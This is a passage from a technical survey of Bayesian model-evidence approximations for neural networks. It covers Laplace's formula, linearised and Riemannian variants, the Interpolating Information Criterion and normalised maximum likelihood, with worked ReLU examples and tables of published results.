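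Aoyagi gives exact values of λ and m for networks with one hidden layer. The method divides the inputs into regions where the same units are active. The network is linear in each region, so the formulas for linear networks apply to each group of units, and the group coefficients add up. For example, in a network with 10 inputs, one output and 20 hidden units that have biases and different boundaries, each unit contributes 11/2, so λ is 110. The network has 240 parameters, and subtracting one per unit for its rescaling symmetry leaves 220, which is twice λ. The proof applies a result for fixed sets of inputs to these regions, although the regions move with the parameters. This is harmless if a unit's boundary shifts only slightly. It needs more justification where a unit's weights and bias are all zero, because tiny changes there can produce any activation pattern the unit allows.

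For deep ReLU networks with continuously distributed inputs, nobody has proved a lower bound that matches Nagayasu and Watanabe's bound, or established the log log n term. The justifications for WBIC and the local estimator also rely on the theory for analytic losses. Lau and colleagues found that their sampler was as accurate as one using the full dataset on a small ReLU network, but this tests the sampling, not the asymptotic theory. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) compares sampled local coefficients with Hessian eigenvalues at five parameter settings of ReLU networks whose output is zero. The networks have one hidden layer of 5 or 10 units, or five hidden layers of 3 to 7 units. The results do not clearly support the relationship that the paper proves for analytic losses.

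## Second remedy: keep a Gaussian but change what it is fitted to

WBIC requires a sampler that explores the whole posterior, and singular BIC requires learning coefficients that are known for only a few kinds of network. Practitioners of Bayesian deep learning usually have a more modest aim, which is to tune each layer's weight-decay strength, and perhaps an unknown noise level, using the gradient of a score computed from the training data. Laplace's formula gives such a score with little computation. These practitioners argue that a score that improves the tuning is useful even if it is some way from the exact evidence.

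Immer and colleagues made this case in 2021. On image data, they paused training every ten passes through the training set, recomputed the curvature, and took 100 gradient steps on the prior precisions with the weights held fixed. This roughly doubled the training time when they used a Kronecker-factored curvature, described below. Cross-validation could have tried only two configurations in that time, whereas their method tuned up to about 400 settings at once. On CIFAR-10 images, a convolutional network tuned this way reached 80.5% test accuracy, against 77.4% when cross-validation chose its weight decay. The method also matched or beat cross-validation on six of eight small regression datasets. Lotfi and colleagues dispute that Laplace scores suit such tasks in modern deep learning.

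Two 2026 papers use this approach. *NestyNet. I. Physics Functions Are Hard to Fit with Neural Networks* sets regularisation strengths with a Gauss–Newton Laplace evidence instead of by trial and error, and *Evidence-Guided Neural Architecture Selection under Uncertainty for Subject-Specific Blood Glucose Forecasting* uses a Laplace evidence to choose between architectures.

### Damping and structured curvature

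Second-order training methods often use damping, which adds a multiple of the identity to the curvature matrix to make it invertible. In Laplace's formula the prior precision δ = 1/τ² already does this, and null directions of J add no penalty to the evidence because the prior's normalising constant cancels their eigenvalues.

Adding further damping ε to every eigenvalue without changing the normalising constant breaks the cancellation and lowers the log evidence by ½ log(1 + ε/δ) for each null direction. If ε is 1% of δ and the network has a million null directions, the log evidence falls by nearly 5,000. Immer and colleagues therefore use no damping beyond the prior.

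Tuning δ also works when J is rank-deficient. With hᵢ again the eigenvalues of JᵀJ/σ², setting the derivative of the log evidence with respect to δ to zero gives

δ‖θ̂‖² = Σᵢ hᵢ / (hᵢ + δ).

The right-hand side counts the directions that the data constrain. Each direction adds a number between 0 and 1, and a null direction adds 0.

The main practical obstacle is the size of the matrix. For a layer with 1000 inputs and 1000 outputs, the curvature block has 10¹² entries. The *Kronecker-factored* approximation replaces each layer's block with a product of two small matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. For the same layer, these two factors have two million entries in total. If the factors have eigenvalues wⱼ and qᵢ, the block's eigenvalues are the products qᵢwⱼ, and the determinant is the product of qᵢwⱼ + δ over all i and j.

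This approximation still does not penalise a dead unit, because the unit adds a zero eigenvalue to one factor of the layer before it and one factor of the layer after it. It does introduce a penalty for the rescaling null directions, because each combines weights from two layers and the approximation sets every entry that links different layers to zero.

Take f(x) = a · max(0, wx) at a = w = 1, with positive inputs whose squares add up to 1000 and σ = τ = 1. The full Gauss–Newton matrix gives a penalty of ½ log 2001 = 3.80. Dropping the entries that link a and w raises the penalty to ½ log 1001² = 6.91, which is the BIC penalty for two parameters. In a larger network, this increase can occur once per hidden unit.

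Immer and colleagues sometimes kept only the diagonal of the matrix, which also ignores interactions between weights in the same layer. They found this effective for tuning convolutional networks, although MacKay had thought such approximations "no good". Their success at tuning does not show that the evidence values are accurate.

### The evidence of the linearised network

At a peak of the posterior, the Gauss–Newton version of Laplace's formula gives the exact evidence of the linearised network, however many null directions J has, because the linearised likelihood is constant along them and only the prior is left to integrate. The linearised network does not capture how the flat set bends, so the formula gave 0.104 instead of 0.067 for the one-unit network at σ = 0.01.

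Linearisation makes the same exchange when the Gaussian is used for prediction, and there it usually helps. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* explains why by splitting each sample into θ̂, a part along the null directions and a remainder. The data do not restrict the null part, so it keeps the prior variance, 1/δ. The null part does not affect the linearised network's training outputs, but it does affect the real network's, because the real network's flat set curves away from the straight null directions. Many of the sampled networks therefore fit the training data badly. In an experiment that supports this explanation, adding training data with the number of parameters fixed raised the rank of the Gauss–Newton matrix, and the underfitting became less severe.

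Linearisation can give the wrong evidence for dead regions. Suppose the one-unit network has one data point at x = 1, with measurement y = 2 and σ = τ = 1. The exact evidence is 0.070, of which 0.027 comes from the half of the prior where the unit is off and 0.043 from the half where it is on. At any point where the unit is off, J is (0, 0), so the network linearised there outputs zero for all parameter values. The linearised evidence is 0.054, twice the true contribution of the dead half, because the linear model treats the unit as off over the whole prior. In general, the linear model extends one activation pattern to all parameter values. Its evidence is always finite but does not account for how much prior probability the pattern has.

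### One function, two scores

In the same example, rescaling the parameters changes the determinant in Laplace's formula. Both a = w = 1 and a = 0.1, w = 10 give the function max(0, x), so they fit the data equally well. The Jacobian at x = 1 is (w, a), so the determinant of the curvature JᵀJ + I is 1 + a² + w². At y = 2, the posterior peaks exactly at (1, 1).

| a and w | a² + w² | Determinant | Laplace's formula | Evidence of the linearised network |
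|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| 0.1 and 10 | 100.01 | 101.01 | 4.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.038 |

The logarithms of the two values from Laplace's formula differ by 50.8. The prior term, which contains the squared norm, accounts for 49.0 of this, and the determinant for 1.8.

The tuned prior precision also changes. The condition for δ above gives 0.41 at (1, 1) and 0.010 at (0.1, 10), so two parameter settings that give the same function would receive weight-decay strengths that differ by a factor of 41.

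The prior density is lower at (0.1, 10), and the exact evidence includes both points, each weighted by its own prior density. The error comes from using one arbitrary point to represent the whole curve of equivalent settings.

At a true peak, the prior determines the choice. Along the curve aw = 1 the squared norm is smallest where a = w, so training to full convergence with weight decay that matches the prior would end at this balanced point. Trained networks seldom meet these conditions. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) describes using pretrained weights in place of the peak as common practice, unless training used weight decay consistent with the prior. The paper calls the result a pragmatic, local estimate around one trained solution. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) notes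 that different parameterisations of the peak give different covariances, which can make Laplace's approximation unstable.

The mode-corrected score in the last column of the table, from *Online Laplace Model Selection Revisited* (Lin, Antorán and Hernández-Lobato, 2023), largely removes the problem. It keeps the first-order term of the expansion, which Laplace's formula drops because the gradient is zero at a peak. At (0.1, 10) the gradient is not zero, and including the term raises the value from 4.6 × 10⁻²⁴ to 0.038. The remaining gap arises because the linear model's output has prior variance a² + w², which is about 100 at (0.1, 10) and 2 at the other point.

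### Networks that training has not brought to a peak

*Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (Antorán, Janz and colleagues, 2022) examines the linearised method when applied to networks trained in the usual way, with small random batches and often early stopping. Such training does not end at a minimum of the regularised loss. The paper's first recommendation is to keep the trained weights as the point of linearisation, but to use the linear model's own best weights in the norm term. Finding those weights is a convex problem and needs no retraining of the network.

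The correction is still needed after more thorough training. In their tests, the predictions tuned with the trained weights and those tuned with the linear model's weights moved further apart as training went on.

*Normalisation layers*, such as batch normalisation, cause a more basic difficulty. They divide a layer's activations by an estimate of their standard deviation, so multiplying the incoming weights by any k > 0 leaves the network's output unchanged. Shrinking k reduces the weight-decay penalty without affecting the fit. The regularised loss therefore has no minimum, and the posterior has no peak around which to apply Laplace's formula.

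The value of k depends on the learning rate, batch size and weight decay. It should not affect the predictions, but with a single prior precision for the whole network it changes the error bars. The Jacobian's entries for the normalised weights scale as 1/k, so doubling those weights divides their curvature by four. If these weights have their own prior precision, tuning it by maximising the evidence also divides it by four, and the two changes cancel. If they share a precision with other weights, no single value can cancel the change in curvature. Antorán and colleagues therefore recommend a separate precision for each normalised group, typically one for each layer.

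They tested both recommendations on networks of up to 46,000 weights with exact curvature, and on ResNet-50, with 23 million parameters and Kronecker-factored curvature. The next table gives ResNet-50's average negative log-likelihood on CIFAR-10 test images, where lower is better. FixUp is a variant without normalisation layers. All versions of a network make the same central predictions and differ only in their uncertainty.

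| Weights in the norm term | Batch norm, one precision | Batch norm, one per layer | FixUp, one precision | FixUp, one per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | 0.570 | 0.567 | 0.412 | 0.360 |
| Linear model's best weights | 0.190 | 0.194 | 0.249 | 0.193 |
| Best weights of a simplified linear model | 0.112 | 0.109 | 0.128 | 0.096 |

Replacing the trained weights helped far more than separating the precisions. Separate precisions mattered most in a different network, a U-net that reconstructs images, and made results worse in a smaller FixUp network.

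The simplified model drops the constant term from the linearisation. In theory this makes no difference for a fully normalised network with a dense output layer, so the gap between 0.190 and 0.112 probably reflects how well the optimisation converged. The simplification is not exact for FixUp, but it gave the best results there. So an evidence approximation that tunes the error bars well is not necessarily the more accurate one.

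These remedies address scale symmetries but have no effect on dead units. In a network without biases, one precision per layer can compensate for ReLU rescaling if every unit in a layer is rescaled by the same factor, but not if only one unit is.

Immer and colleagues tune the prior while the network is still far from any minimum, which seems to violate Laplace's assumptions even more clearly. Lin and colleagues show that the score used for this tuning is still a lower bound on the evidence of the network linearised at its current weights. The bound is exact when the weights and the tuned settings are both optimal.

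They compared the bound with the mode-corrected score on five small regression datasets, using networks with one hidden layer of 50 units. Tuning by the bound gave the best or nearly the best test likelihood on all five. The mode-corrected score is closer to the linear model's evidence, but it led to larger, less stable steps and did worst of all the methods on two datasets. Immer and colleagues had also tried a similar correction and found that it took more computation and did not work well.

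### Making the score independent of scale

*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) distinguishes rescaling a unit from changing coordinates, which are easy to confuse. Rescaling moves the weights to a different point, where the same prior has a different density. A change of coordinates relabels the same point. If ψ = 10w replaces w, the prior density of ψ is a tenth of that of w, but the posterior is ten times as wide, so Laplace's evidence stays the same.

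The Laplace evidence stays the same under a change of coordinates only if every part of the formula is converted. Kristiadi and colleagues computed a log evidence of −212.7 for one trained network, then rewrote its weights as separate lengths and directions. Applying the formula again without the conversion gave −227.1, although the fit term was −143.4 both times. Converting every part removes such differences but doesn't deal with rescaling, which Kristiadi and colleagues leave to future work.

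*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (Pal and Rai, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) addresses the rescaling symmetry. The method selects one representative from each set of weight settings that rescaling connects, fits a Laplace approximation there with a single prior precision, and maps the prior back to the original weights.

In the one-unit network, if the representative is the balanced point, multiplying a by 10 and dividing w by 10 takes (0.1, 10) to (1, 1). A prior precision of 1 at (1, 1) becomes 100 for a and 0.01 for w at (0.1, 10). The weighted squared norm at (0.1, 10) is then 100 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 100 = 2, and the determinant divided by that of the prior precision is 3, the same values as at (1, 1).

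Pal and Rai's method has a setting γ between 0 and 1. They show that the score and the linearised predictions do not depend on scale, whatever the value of γ, and they choose γ together with the prior precision by maximising the score. In their experiments, the standard method gave different results for rescaled copies of the same network, while theirs gave identical results.

However, the prior now depends on the weights at which training stopped, so the score is no longer the evidence of a model specified before the data arrived. The method also handles only the rescaling symmetry. A dead unit is still dead at its representative, and the linearised network there still treats the unit as off over the whole prior.

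### Approximations that follow the bend

Other researchers let the approximation curve along with the flat set. *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks* starts from the usual Gaussian but treats the loss as a height over the parameter space and measures distance along the resulting surface, so the same change in parameters covers more distance on a steep slope than on the flat. The metric is I + ∇L∇Lᵀ, where L is the regularised loss.

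To generate a sample, the method draws a displacement from the Gaussian, uses it as the starting velocity at θ̂, and follows the resulting *geodesic*, the surface's counterpart of a straight line. The path bends away from areas where the loss rises steeply, so it tends to stay where the loss is low.

With a small convolutional network trained on 5000 MNIST images, predictions averaged over such samples were 96.7% accurate, compared with 88.7% for the plain Gaussian, 94.9% for the linearised network and 95.0% for the trained network alone. On a two-dimensional classification problem with an untuned prior, the plain Gaussian was 48.9% accurate, which is chance level, and the curved version was 87.1% accurate.

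The method has to solve a differential equation for every sample, which takes more computation as the number of data points and parameters grows. It still depends on the prior. The paper reports that the method performs poorly when the Hessian is extremely degenerate, because the starting velocities along nearly flat directions become huge.

Its fully connected test networks use tanh, so those tests do not involve dead regions. In a ReLU network, the slope of the loss can jump where a unit switches on or off, and the geodesic equation, which uses the Hessian, does not account for the jump. *Riemannian Laplace Approximation with the Fisher Metric* (2023) uses a different metric, which makes the approximation exact for any target that a smooth, invertible map can produce from a Gaussian. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) continues this line of work.

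*Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* replaces the single Gaussian draw with a random walk of many small steps. At each step, the method recomputes the Gauss–Newton matrix at the current weights and moves only in directions that change the outputs on the training data. A walk of one step corresponds to linearised Laplace. The paper reports the following test accuracies for a network of 44,000 parameters on the two MNIST-type datasets and one of 270,000 on CIFAR-10.

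| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian samples in the network itself | 14.6% | 9.8% | 71.7% |
| Gaussian samples in the linearised network | 92.6% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Random walk | 98.7% | 90.6% | 90.5% |

The plain Gaussian did less badly on CIFAR-10 because the experiment used a high prior precision there, which keeps the samples close to the trained weights.

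The random walk leaves out every direction in which the training outputs stay constant, which includes changes to a dead unit's weights as well as rescaling. The weights of a dead unit in the first layer therefore never move, so the walk gives no probability to the part of the posterior in which the unit is on. The proof that the flat sets are smooth surfaces assumes a full-rank Jacobian, so it doesn't cover the regions where J loses row rank.

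Neither curved method provides a new value for the evidence. The Riemannian paper tunes its prior by maximising the ordinary Laplace formula, and the random walk produces samples without a normalising constant. The paper on invariance describes how each function could be given a single probability directly, by integrating the approximate posterior over all parameter settings that produce the same outputs, but it calls this impractical because of its complexity.

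## Third remedy: integrate over outputs instead of parameters

When a network has more parameters than outputs on the data (d > N), most directions in parameter space do not affect the fit, and much of the work of repairing a Gaussian approximation is dealing with those directions. Hodgkinson and colleagues avoid them by integrating over the N outputs instead of the d parameters.

Hodgkinson and colleagues study models that have d > N and fit the data exactly. They argue that criteria such as BIC, WBIC and singular BIC use the wrong limit for these models. All three let the number of data points grow while the model stays fixed, so the data eventually outweigh the prior. But if many parameter settings fit exactly, the likelihood is the same at all of them and only the prior distinguishes between them. Hodgkinson and colleagues therefore keep d and N fixed and let the noise shrink to zero.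 The resulting score, the *Interpolating Information Criterion* (IIC), compares models that fit the same data exactly, and lower values are better.

### Deriving the criterion

Let E be the set of parameter settings that fit the data exactly, and let θ* be the point in E with the highest prior density. Let θ₀ be the point with the highest prior density overall, so θ₀ = 0 for a Gaussian prior centred at zero.

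As the noise goes to zero, the evidence tends to p_out(y), the output prior's density at the data. By the coarea formula,

p_out(y) = ∫_E p(θ) / √det(JJᵀ) dS.

For a network this integral is still too hard to compute, so Hodgkinson and colleagues concentrate the prior by replacing p(θ) with a density proportional to p(θ)^(1/s), which is a Gaussian of variance s if p is a standard normal. As s shrinks, the integral increasingly depends on the part of E near θ*, and Laplace's method applies within E. E excludes every direction that changes the outputs, and the prior supplies the curvature along the d − N directions that remain.

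Let H* be the matrix of second derivatives of −log p along E at θ*, and H₀ the matrix of its second derivatives over the whole parameter space at θ₀. The integral over E contributes d − N Gaussian factors, and the normalising constant of the concentrated prior contributes d. All but N of them cancel in the ratio:

p_out(y) ≈ (2πs)^(−N/2) · e^(−Δ/s) · √( det H₀ / (det H* · det JJᵀ) ),

where Δ = log p(θ₀) − log p(θ*). Because of this cancellation, the score has no counterpart of BIC's penalty (d/2) log n.

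The last step chooses s to maximise this expression, which gives s = 2Δ/N. Taking minus the logarithm, multiplying by 2/N and dropping constants then gives

IIC = log Δ + (1/N) log det(JJᵀ) + (1/N) log( det H* / det H₀ ) − log N.

The difference in log evidence between two models is −N/2 times their difference in IIC. With 10,000 outputs, an IIC lower by 0.01 means a log evidence higher by 50.

In the limit of small σ² and s, the evidence concentrates around the ordinary posterior peak if both shrink at the same rate, but around θ₀, regardless of the data, if s shrinks first.

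### What each term measures

The first term is called the iterated log prior because it is the logarithm of a difference of log densities. It measures how far the parameters must move from the prior's peak to fit the data. Under a standard normal prior, that difference, Δ, is half the squared length of θ*. The term plays the role of the log-likelihood in BIC, because the likelihood cannot distinguish models that all fit the data exactly.

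The second term measures sharpness. It uses JJᵀ because the determinant of JᵀJ is zero whenever d > N. Smaller eigenvalues of JJᵀ mean that the outputs change less when the parameters move, which lowers the score.

The third term, the relative curvature, compares how quickly the prior falls off along E near θ* with how quickly it falls off around its own peak. If it falls off faster along E, fewer exact fits have high prior density, which raises the score. The term −log N comes from the choice of s and is the same for every model of a given dataset, so it does not affect the ranking.

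Take the network f(x) = a · max(0, wx) with a standard normal prior and one data point, y = 1 at x = 1. Here θ* = (1, 1). At θ*, Δ is 1, JJᵀ is 2, and the curvature of −log p along the curve aw = 1 is 2. H₀ is the identity, so the IIC is 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39.

Before tuning, at s = 1, the approximation gives 0.073, compared with an exact noise-free evidence of 0.067. At the tuned value, s = 2, the approximation gives 0.086 and the exact value is 0.074. The error is larger at s = 2 because Laplace's method assumes a small s, while the last step sets s to 2Δ/N, which need not be small.

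### Linear regression

In a linear model with design matrix X, one output per data point and a Gaussian prior, E is flat and the curvature term is zero. The approximation is then exact for every s, and the criterion becomes, up to a constant,

IIC = 2 log ‖θ*‖ + (1/n) log det(XXᵀ) − log n,

where θ* is the shortest parameter vector that fits the data.

For example, let X have the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and let the measurements be 1 and 2. The shortest exact fit is θ* = (0, 1, 1). The table shows what happens when we add a fourth feature (column) to X.

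| Added column | ‖θ*‖² | det(XXᵀ) | IIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 3 | 0.549 |
| (1, 2) | 0.667 | 9 | 0.000 |
| (1, −1) | 1.667 | 9 | 0.916 |

Adding either column triples the determinant, which adds 0.549 to the score. The column (1, 2) is proportional to the measurements, so a much shorter vector now fits them and the total score falls. The column (1, −1) shortens the vector only slightly, so the total score rises. Multiplying X by a constant has no effect, because the changes in the two terms cancel. None of these comparisons is possible with BIC because, when the noise level is fitted to the data, BIC contains the logarithm of the residual error, which is minus infinity for every exact fit.

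Hodgkinson and colleagues tested the formula on *random Fourier features*, which are sines and cosines of random projections of the inputs. They fitted linear models with varying numbers of features to 1000 examples drawn at random from MNIST, and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. The prediction error of such models typically shows *double descent*, in which it falls, rises to a peak as the number of features approaches the number of data points, and falls again beyond that point. Outside the critical region around the peak, BIC for the smaller models and the IIC for the larger ones together traced the same shape.

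They treat this as a test that any criterion for such models should pass. The test is limited because the IIC is exact in linear models, so the experiment does not test the approximation along a curved E. The two halves of the curve also come from different formulas, so the result does not show that the criterion can compare a model that fits exactly with one that does not.

Hodgkinson and colleagues also propose an explanation for the second descent. If the prior's variance shrinks like 1/d as the number of parameters d grows, the output prior concentrates, and d plays the same role in the integral over outputs as the sample size does in ordinary regression. The evidence can then rise with d.

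### What the rank assumptions exclude

The derivation requires the two earlier conditions, that p(θ)/√det(JJᵀ) has a finite integral and that J has full row rank at every exact fit. It also assumes smooth outputs, although Hodgkinson and colleagues say this condition can be relaxed considerably.

A dead region with positive prior probability violates the integrability condition, but this matters little if the region cannot fit the data. In the one-unit network at y = 1, the formula still describes the half of the prior where the unit is on. At y = 0, the half where the unit is off fits the data exactly, so θ* is the origin, Δ and det(JJᵀ) are both zero, and the IIC is minus infinity.

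The IIC is minus infinity at any exact fit where J lacks full row rank, so it ranks such a model above every model with a finite score. For the network f(x) = b · max(0, ax + c) + e on the inputs 0, 1 and 2, the measurements 1, 2 and 3 lie on a straight line. The best exact fit has the unit on for all three inputs, J has rank 2, and the IIC is minus infinity. If the last measurement is 3.001, an exact fit requires the unit to be off for the first input, J has rank 3, and the IIC is about −0.23. With noise of 0.01, the two datasets are practically indistinguishable and their exact evidences are nearly equal.

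Sard's theorem shows that this is rare when the measurements have continuous noise. It states that the outputs a smooth map produces at rank-deficient points fill zero volume. Within an activation region, a ReLU network's outputs are polynomials in its parameters, so random noise almost never puts the data on an output produced by a rank-deficient setting inside such a region. This argument does not apply when the targets are class labels of 0 and 1, or when repeated inputs have the same target, since repeated inputs give identical rows of J.

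Two repairs seem possible, though neither appears in the published work on the criterion. The first keeps some noise by replacing det(s·JJᵀ) with det(s·JJᵀ + σ²I). Each zero eigenvalue then contributes log σ² instead of minus infinity, which matches the rate at which the exact evidence grows. However, the score now depends on σ, and for a Gaussian prior it is close to the evidence of the linearised network, with the errors described earlier.

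The other option is to apply the formula separately in each activation region where J has full row rank, and to add the contributions of the remaining regions, computed with the noise kept. This is easy for the one-unit network, but a large network has far too many regions to list, and a score computed only in the region around θ* would omit the others.

### Rank in trained networks

Hodgkinson and colleagues report no measurements for their remark that J often has full row rank in practice. Theory supports it for wide networks. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) proves full row rank outside a set of measure zero for certain architectures. No such result can hold for an ordinary fully connected ReLU network, because a whole layer can be dead throughout an open region of parameter space. For networks that learn modular addition, *Why Do You Grok?*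 (2024) shows that JJᵀ is very likely to have full rank at a random initialisation if the network is wide enough, and is always singular if it is too narrow.

These results do not describe the trained network. *Checkable NTK Positivity and Finite-Width Gradient Descent for Scalar- and Vector-Valued PINNs* (2026) does bound the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ from below throughout training, but only for sufficiently wide networks that learn to satisfy physical equations.

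The best measurements come from Ameli, van der Heide and colleagues (2025), who computed the determinant for trained image classifiers in *Determinant Estimation under Memory Constraints and Neural Scaling Laws*. Each of their figures is an average over five trained networks, and dividing it by the ten outputs per image gives the criterion's sharpness term.

| Network and data | 64-bit arithmetic | 32-bit | 16-bit |
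|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet9, 1000 CIFAR-10 images | −0.05 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| ResNet9, 2500 CIFAR-10 images | −0.45 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| ResNet18, 1000 CIFAR-10 images | −1.55 | −1.21 | −0.63 |
| MobileNet, 2500 MNIST images | −8.10 | −6.94 | −2.67 |

All the values are finite, as expected if J has full row rank, but this doesn't prove full row rank, because rounding usually turns an eigenvalue of exactly zero into a tiny nonzero number. One eigenvalue of 10⁻¹⁶ among 10,000 would change the average by only 0.004, which is too small to detect in these figures.

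The matrices are close to singular. Ameli and colleagues report that the matrices' largest eigenvalues are more than 10¹² times their smallest, a range that 32-bit arithmetic cannot resolve. On MobileNet, moving from 64 to 32 bits changes the term by 1.16, and the change varies between networks.

Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, fitted an inverse gamma curve to the distribution of eigenvalues near zero for VGG11, ResNet9 and ResNet18 networks trained on 1000 CIFAR-10 images. The inverse gamma density vanishes faster than any power of the eigenvalue near zero, which suggests that the eigenvalues do not pile up there, although the fit cannot rule out a few that are exactly zero.

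The determinant is also hard to compute. *Stochastic Marginal Likelihood Gradients using Neural Tangent Kernels* (2023) states that the computation needed is proportional to N²d for forming JJᵀ and to N³ for its determinant. For ResNet50 and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, JJᵀ is a 500,000-by-500,000 matrix, and the exact calculation took Ameli and colleagues 8.8 days.

They also developed a shortcut for estimating the determinant. Adding one data point multiplies the determinant by a factor that shrinks roughly like a power of n, so they fitted this pattern on 5000 images and extrapolated to the rest. This took an hour and a half and gave an error of 0.02%. The shortcut is less reliable on small samples. For MobileNet, extrapolating from 500 images to 2500 gave a sharpness term of −6.23 instead of −8.10.

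### When the best exact fit is not unique

The criterion also assumes that θ* is unique and that H* is invertible. ReLU networks with a Gaussian prior can violate these assumptions even where J has full row rank.

Suppose the shortest exact fit has an unused hidden unit whose weights are all zero. For any q between 0 and 1, we can multiply all the incoming and outgoing weights of an active unit in the same layer by √q, and give the unused unit the active unit's original weights multiplied by √(1 − q). The two units together produce the same output as the active unit did alone, with the same sum of squared weights, so every q gives another shortest exact fit. The prior is constant along this curve, so H* has a zero eigenvalue and the IIC is minus infinity.

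For a network with two ReLU units and one data point at x = 1, y = 1, the smallest-norm parameters that fit the data exactly form an arc on which JJᵀ = 2. The exact noise-free evidence is 0.113, but the criterion is minus infinity. The sources on the criterion do not discuss this case.

A possible repair, again unpublished, is to apply Laplace's method only in the directions perpendicular to the arc and multiply by the arc's length. For this network it gives 0.046, exactly the contribution of the region where both units are on. The rest of the evidence comes from the regions where only one unit is on. In a large network, finding the whole family of shortest fits and measuring its volume would be much harder.

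Reordering the hidden units also gives equally good copies of θ*, even when every unit is used. Multiplying the evidence by the number of copies, which is k! for a layer of k distinct units, accounts for them. The IIC omits this factor. For 100 units and 1000 outputs, including it would lower the score by 0.73, so the omission can matter when comparing networks of different widths.

θ* is hard to find because training does not necessarily end at the exact fit with the highest prior density under a chosen prior. Hodgkinson and colleagues note that any exact fit is the best one under some prior. For example, the trained weights are the best exact fit under a Gaussian centred on them, but then Δ is zero and the score is again minus infinity. The prior has to be fixed before training for the comparison to be meaningful.

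### Later work on the criterion

*A PAC-Bayesian Perspective on the Interpolating Information Criterion* (Hodgkinson, Salomone and colleagues, 2023) derives an upper bound on the average test error of parameters drawn from the noise-free posterior. The bound increases with the IIC and also contains a term for the randomness of the data. It holds in the limit where the noise first vanishes and the dataset then grows.

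The bound requires J to have full rank at every parameter setting, not only at the exact fits. Ordinary networks with hidden layers do not meet this condition. If all the weights are zero, every input produces the same hidden values, so the rows of J for a given output are identical.

Hu and Hodgkinson (2026), in *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators*, extend the criterion to linear models with priors proportional to exp(−Σ|θⱼ|^p / s), where p = 2 gives the Gaussian. For p = 1, which favours solutions with many zero parameters, Laplace's method fails because the prior has a sharp corner wherever a parameter is zero. They instead integrate the exponential decay away from θ* directly, and the curvature term becomes the logarithm of a volume.

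They varied the number of random Fourier features on eight datasets and compared the score with the test error. The rank correlation was at least 0.93 on seven datasets for p = 1, 2 and 3, and between 0.78 and 0.85 on the eighth, a set of facial and oral temperature measurements. These correlations may arise largely because both quantities fall as the number of features grows. Polynomial features, which predicted the temperature data poorly, gave a better test. With them, the score no longer fell steadily but followed the test error.

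The formula for p > 2 appears to be wrong. Multiplying all the measurements by c should raise the score by 2 log c, but the published formula raises it by p log c. The mistake seems to come from the determinant of the curvature along E, where the derivation replaces a projection matrix with the identity. It does not affect the formulas for p = 1 and p = 2.

Hu and Hodgkinson also find that, for p > 2, no best s exists once d exceeds np/(p − 2), and they take this as a failure of the evidence itself. But unless all the measurements are zero, the exact noise-free evidence tends to zero as the prior becomes very narrow or very wide, so a best scale does exist. The failure therefore comes from using Laplace's method when s is not small.

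Hu and Hodgkinson still assume full row rank and squared error, so their extension covers neither singular J nor cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Under cross-entropy, a classifier fits the data when its outputs satisfy inequalities, so there is no single output vector y at which to evaluate p_out. Hodgkinson and colleagues suggest replacing cross-entropy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the labels.

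## Normalised maximum likelihood: why its normaliser is infinite, and the codes proposed instead

Unlike the evidence, normalised maximum likelihood (NML) needs no prior over the parameters. It measures how briefly a model can encode the data, based on the model's best fit to each possible dataset. The best fit depends only on which functions a network can compute, so redundant parameters do not affect NML. However, the NML normaliser is infinite for nearly every regression model, whatever the rank of the Jacobian J.

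### Code lengths and regret

A code gives every possible dataset its own string of symbols. If the receiver has to recognise where each string ends, only a few strings can be short. *Foundation of Calculating Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Continuous Probability Models* (Suzuki, Fukuzawa and Yamanishi, 2024) states this limit as the Kraft–McMillan inequality. If L(y) is the length of the string for dataset y in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits), the sum of exp(−L(y)) over all datasets is at most 1. For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum. Any probability distribution q therefore gives a valid code with lengths −log q(y).

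Under a given model, the most favourable description of y would have length −log p(y | θ̂(y)), where θ̂(y) is the best fit to y. No code has these lengths, because the best-fit likelihoods of all datasets add up to more than 1. NML divides them by their total:

q_NML(y) = p(y | θ̂(y)) / C, where C = ∫ p(z | θ̂(z)) dz.

The logarithm of the normaliser C is the *parametric complexity*, the smallest constant that can be added to every best-fit code length to give a valid code.

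Take two tosses of a coin whose bias can be anything from 0 to 1. The best-fit probabilities add up to 2.5.

| Tosses | Best-fit probability | NML | Evidence, uniform prior on the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 1 | 0.4 | 0.333 |
| tails, tails | 1 | 0.4 | 0.333 |
| heads, tails | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.167 |
| tails, heads | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.167 |

A code's *regret* on a dataset is its length minus the best-fit length. The regret of NML is log 2.5 = 0.92 on all four sequences. The regret of the evidence is 0.41 on the mixed sequences and 1.10 on the others. Yuri Shtarkov proved in 1987 that no code has a smaller worst-case regret than NML. The probabilities under each code sum to 1, so a code that differs from NML must give some dataset less probability than NML does, and its regret on that dataset exceeds log C.

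Normalised maximum likelihood selects the model with the smallest value of −log p(y | θ̂(y)) + log C. Adding distributions to a model can improve the fit but cannot lower C.

### Four ways to lose the normaliser

Start with linear regression, y = Xθ plus Gaussian noise of known variance σ², where X has rank r. The best fit is the point nearest to y in the r-dimensional space of outputs that the model can produce. The best-fit likelihood falls off in the N − r directions perpendicular to that space and stays constant in the other r. If we count only datasets whose fitted outputs lie in a region of volume V, then

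C = V / (2πσ²)^(r/2).

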